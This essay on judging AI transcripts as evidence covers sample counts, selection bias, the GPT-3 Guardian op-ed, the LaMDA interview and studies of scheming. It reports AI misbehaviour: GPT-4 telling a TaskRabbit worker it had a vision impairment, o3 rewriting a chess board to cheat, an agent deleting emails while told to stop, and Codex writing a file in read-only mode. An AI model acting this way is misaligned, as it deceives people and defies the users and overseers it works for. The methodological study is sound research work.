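Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0, so p is approximately 3/n when p is small. The rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 sessions without a case, or 0.1% after 3,000.

The 3/n limit applies only to sessions whose outcome is known. If 30 of 3,000 sessions crashed and the behaviour appears in none of the other 2,970, it could still have occurred in 1% of all sessions, because it may have caused every crash.

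Both formulas also assume that the sessions are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose a behaviour always occurs on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Running ten prompts 300 times each produces 3,000 sessions, but there is only a 1% chance that the ten include a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Neither formula fits red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave and adjust each message to the last reply. The number of attempts is still worth reporting, because it shows how hard the testers had to try.

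A single genuine transcript can support the claim that a model can do something under the recorded conditions, but showing that the model does it often, or more often than last year's model, requires counts across sessions.

### Three famous transcripts

In September 2020 The Guardian ran an opinion piece presented as the work of a robot, OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Tobitt (2020) interviewed Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned it, in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*. A student, Liam Porr, had GPT-3 write eight articles from a prompt that set the topic and supplied the opening lines. Fontanella-Khan then combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. She said that running just one would have lost the variety, running all eight seemed too much, and editors do the same with human writers. An essay from New York University's ITP graduate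 programme objected that human writers don't usually hand in eight versions for an editor to cut and paste together.

The objection is a good one, because picking the best parts of eight drafts has a much larger effect than picking the best draft. Say each paragraph has a 30% chance of being good, independently of the others. A draft of six paragraphs has less than a 0.1% chance of being good throughout, but an editor who can take each paragraph from any of eight drafts has about a 70% chance of assembling six good ones. The published piece was probably better than any of the eight drafts, though Fontanella-Khan thought it was "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". The newspaper disclosed the editing, but only at the end of the piece. Putting the eight drafts online would have taken very little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

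In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an interview with the company's chatbot LaMDA, to support the idea that it might be sentient. In a note at the top, Lemoine (2022) explained that he and a collaborator had joined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts but none of LaMDA's responses. An internal version of the document gives more detail. Lemoine held four of the conversations on 28 March, and the collaborator held five more two days later. They shortened the text, changed the order of some exchanges and left out tangents that had no direct bearing on sentience. They also joined some of LaMDA's replies where the prompt between them had only asked it to continue.

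Keeping the replies word for word doesn't preserve their meaning, because a chatbot's reply depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Near the start, one of the prompts marked as edited is a request for LaMDA to confirm that it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and LaMDA agrees. A reader can't see the original prompt or what came before it. Lemoine also wrote that LaMDA's personality varied from one conversation to another, and that this was potentially among the most important things the two had learned. The merged transcript hides this variation, which nine separate transcripts would have shown. The internal version included links to the full conversations, so colleagues could check the editing.

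The third case is the best-known account of a language model lying to someone. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a short excerpt from one test. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block programs. The worker asks whether it is a robot. The model reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and replies that it has a vision impairment. The excerpt ends when the worker provides the solution.

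OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the full transcript. ARC's evaluation team, which has since become METR, later released a much longer record, though it redacted the exact wording of the prompts. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the excerpt had left out:

- The prompt told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and gave it a TaskRabbit login and a false name.
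- The model had no browser. A researcher carried out its commands and typed back what the web pages showed.
- When the model planned to pass a CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that line with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.
- By the time the model returned with the worker's last solution, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the session.

The excerpt therefore stops just before the attempt failed. But the model wrote the lie, and the released record contains no instruction to deceive the worker, other than by using a false name. The record is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie to a person to finish a task, but poor evidence that it could plan and carry out such a scheme alone, which OpenAI didn't claim. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the versions ARC tested as ineffective at replicating themselves, and says in a footnote that its examples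 are "cherry picked".

### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute complain that people who retell the TaskRabbit story often leave out the researcher's help. They also wrote in July 2025 that the prompts and transcript were not public, overlooking ARC's longer record. They argue more broadly that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, relies too much on such stories, as research on ape language did in the 1970s.

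In the most famous of the ape stories, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers had written down the feats that impressed them, but nobody had counted the combinations that fitted nothing in sight. Without that count, nobody could tell how often an apt pair would come up by chance. She seemed to have combined two words to name something new, but the records couldn't rule out coincidence.

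Herb Terrace's complete records of the chimpanzee Nim, which had exposed the trainers' prompting, also preserved the dull material. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, but it only repeated those for "give", "orange", "eat", "me" and "you" in various orders. Terrace suggested that apes had simply learned to keep signing until a treat arrived. After he published his results in 1979, funding for ape language research collapsed.

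Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming or from browsing models' reasoning. Most papers report rates, but their discussion often focuses on a few compelling examples. Many studies also lack a control condition. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing each example with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

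Counting the transcripts that show a behavior isn't enough if the behavior is defined too loosely. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues in which models played chess against a much stronger program. They accept that o3 often tried to cheat, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one.

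They concede that the analogy is imperfect, since AI models improve every few months and chimpanzees don't, so waiting for every possible control could make a finding useless. Another difference favours their case, because a researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times in an afternoon, whereas Washoe could be shown her first swan only once. If the model is still available, researchers rarely have a good excuse for publishing a striking transcript without reporting how often the behaviour occurs.

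### When one case is enough

Some analyses don't need to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the evidence an analysis needs depends on its purpose. A few confirmed incidents can be enough to document a rare danger, such as a deleted database. Showing that a behaviour tends to accompany success requires a well-calibrated way of labelling it, and a causal claim requires attention to both missed cases and false alarms.

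For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 sessions contain the behaviour. A judge model catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags about 30 sessions in total. Someone looking for dangerous incidents can read all 30 and keep the 10 real ones, but anyone who publishes the judge's count as a rate will report about 3% when the true rate is 1%.

Demanding too much evidence is also risky. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments which wait for strong evidence will neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lull engineers into ignoring safety warnings before the tenth. The arithmetic for zero cases supports their argument, since nine launches without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 28% per launch. Even the 24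 flights that the whole shuttle fleet had completed by then are compatible with a risk of up to 12%.

The same applies to rare harms from language models. If a model does something disastrous in one session in a million, a test of 3,000 sessions will find nothing 99.7% of the time. At ten million sessions a day, the disaster will still happen about ten times daily. People can learn far more from one confirmed case than from a test that found nothing.

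Summerfield and colleagues reply that a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be mistaken or cheating, and only a pattern over many points can show which. They also warn that lowering the standard of evidence because the stakes are high encourages groupthink and harms the field's credibility. They consider a model that is able but not inclined to scheme less dangerous than one that is inclined to, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This offers little reassurance if the person giving the instructions means harm.

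The tennis example is persuasive about motives but less persuasive about damage. A deleted database is a loss whether the agent schemed or blundered, and its owner needs backups either way. But a claim of scheming is about why a model acted and what it would do again, and one transcript can seldom establish either. People can also act on weak evidence without calling it strong. Casper and colleagues first want regulators to help identify and study risks, and a few worrying cases are reason enough for that.

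Even a transcript offered as an existence proof must be genuine, and it must include the instructions and enough of the earlier turns to show that nobody told the model to do what it did. If the model is still available, researchers should also resume the session several times from just before the act to see whether it was a fluke.

### Transcripts that users share

Many well-known transcripts come from ordinary users. Soon after Microsoft announced its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became hostile and threatened them. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Outsiders had to rely on what users chose to post, and could not tell how many ordinary conversations there had been for each alarming one.

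In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to collect such posts systematically. They searched X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or alarm. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence, and the researchers merged posts about the same incident.

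| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Shared links usually contain more of the conversation than screenshots do, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider the links impossible to fake, but they come only from chatbots. Screenshots can show agents at work, but people can doctor them or crop out the part that explains what happened.

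The collection is most useful as evidence that certain behaviours occur outside laboratories. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted that it was in read-only mode and then wrote a file anyway. If the posts are authentic, they are evidence against the criticism that such behaviour appears only in scenarios researchers contrived to produce it.

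Incidents also became more common in the data, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of incidents that people post is roughly

sessions × share with the behaviour × chance that the user notices and posts it

A rise in any of the three would raise the count. If people used agents twice as much in the last month as in the first, and were about two and a half times as likely to post what went wrong, the count would rise 4.9-fold even if models behaved the same way.

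Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two measures of general discussion. Posts that passed the first screening increased 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI increased 1.3-fold, so incidents rose faster than public complaint. But this doesn't show that the models changed. Several new agents came out during those months, and their early users included many programmers, who are likely to recognise odd behaviour and post a screenshot of it. A famous incident may also encourage others to post theirs. The researchers acknowledge that wider use or new reporting habits could explain the rise. Its p-value (about 5 in a trillion) rules out only chance variation in the daily counts.

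Sharing habits also affect which behaviours appear. People post about a deleted hard drive, but they mostly don't notice a subtle mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer. The study found no clear case of such a mismatch. Employees may also not be free to post what happened at work. The mix of incidents therefore reflects what X users notice and are willing to share, which may be quite different from what models most often do.

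Companies are better placed to measure how often a behaviour occurs because they have the whole record. Williams and colleagues, for example, could count misbehaviour in OpenAI's own traffic. If companies published rates for the behaviours that users complain about, it would be much easier to judge how typical a viral screenshot is.

### What to publish and what it costs

Releasing every transcript is most useful to readers, who can then do their own counts and look for behaviours the researchers missed. Kirgis and colleagues want this to be the default for major benchmarks and new models, with restricted access where necessary. Some benchmark leaderboards, including those of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, have begun to release logs. But few people will read them all, since 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Model developers and benchmark creators also worry about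 trade secrets, users' privacy and contamination, which happens when test answers leak into the data that future models learn from.

Publishing a random sample takes less work. Anything that occurs in at least 5% of sessions has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 60, so a reader who sees 60 random transcripts beside the three most alarming ones gets a fair idea of what was normal. The researchers should draw the sample from all the sessions they started, including those that broke off, and shouldn't replace the boring ones. The main drawback is a longer appendix.

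Published transcripts need a stated selection rule. Readers learn much more from "the three highest harm scores among 3,000 sessions" than from "selected examples". Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to do this for anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their creators. They list the source of every story, 16 of which are new first-hand accounts, and explain that they mostly left out staged tests of manipulation. They made an exception for TaskRabbit, and their retelling includes the human help. They also hope the collection demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, but 26 stories can't show that, because they picked each one for being surprising.

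Reporting the number of sessions run takes almost no effort. The count should include pilots and sessions from any scenarios that the researchers tried and dropped. Pre-registration helps by fixing the planned number and the selection rule in advance.

An edited transcript should show where the cuts are and how many turns each one removed, and it should never present several sessions as one. ARC's longer record of the TaskRabbit test is a good example. It uses different colours for text from the model, the software, the simulated browser and the researcher, so readers can see which line of reasoning a person wrote. ARC also removed the worker's username and the account details, which protects people without hiding what the model did.

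Some transcripts should stay private because they contain personal information or working instructions for an attack. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts where possible and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. But the most dangerous sessions are also the most likely to be withheld. If 60 of 3,000 sessions contain harmful help and the researchers withhold 50 of them, the rate in the public archive is 0.3% instead of 2%. Researchers can prevent this by listing every withheld session in the archive, with its condition, its outcome and the reason for withholding it.

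### Questions for a reader

These questions apply to almost any published transcript or collection of them. The answers here are for *Scheming in the wild*.

- Is the claim that something can happen, how often it happens, or why? Shaffer Shane and colleagues mainly claim that certain behaviours occur in real use, which their transcripts can support. They also report a rise in incidents, which is a finding about posts and may or may not reflect the models.
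- How many sessions were there? Nobody outside the AI companies knows. The researchers say that they would need this number to estimate how prone models are to scheming.
- Who chose the transcripts, and how? Users chose what to post, search terms picked out some of those posts, and two language models filtered them. The researchers published their scoring rules, so others can check that step.
- What is missing from the transcripts? Screenshots often lack the system prompt and the earlier turns. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Its owner later released the system prompt, which did not explicitly call for this, but few incidents come with such a check.
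- How reliable are the labels? On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. That is too few posts to detect a low rate of false alarms. If Claude wrongly accepted just 1 in 500 of the 183,420 screened posts, about 370 of the 895 would be mistakes. Also, 516 of the 698 incidents had the lowest score that qualified.
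- Could an ordinary mistake explain what happened? Often it could, and the researchers accept this for most of the worst harms. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked it to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. That is a serious failure, but misreading the request would explain it without any hidden goal.
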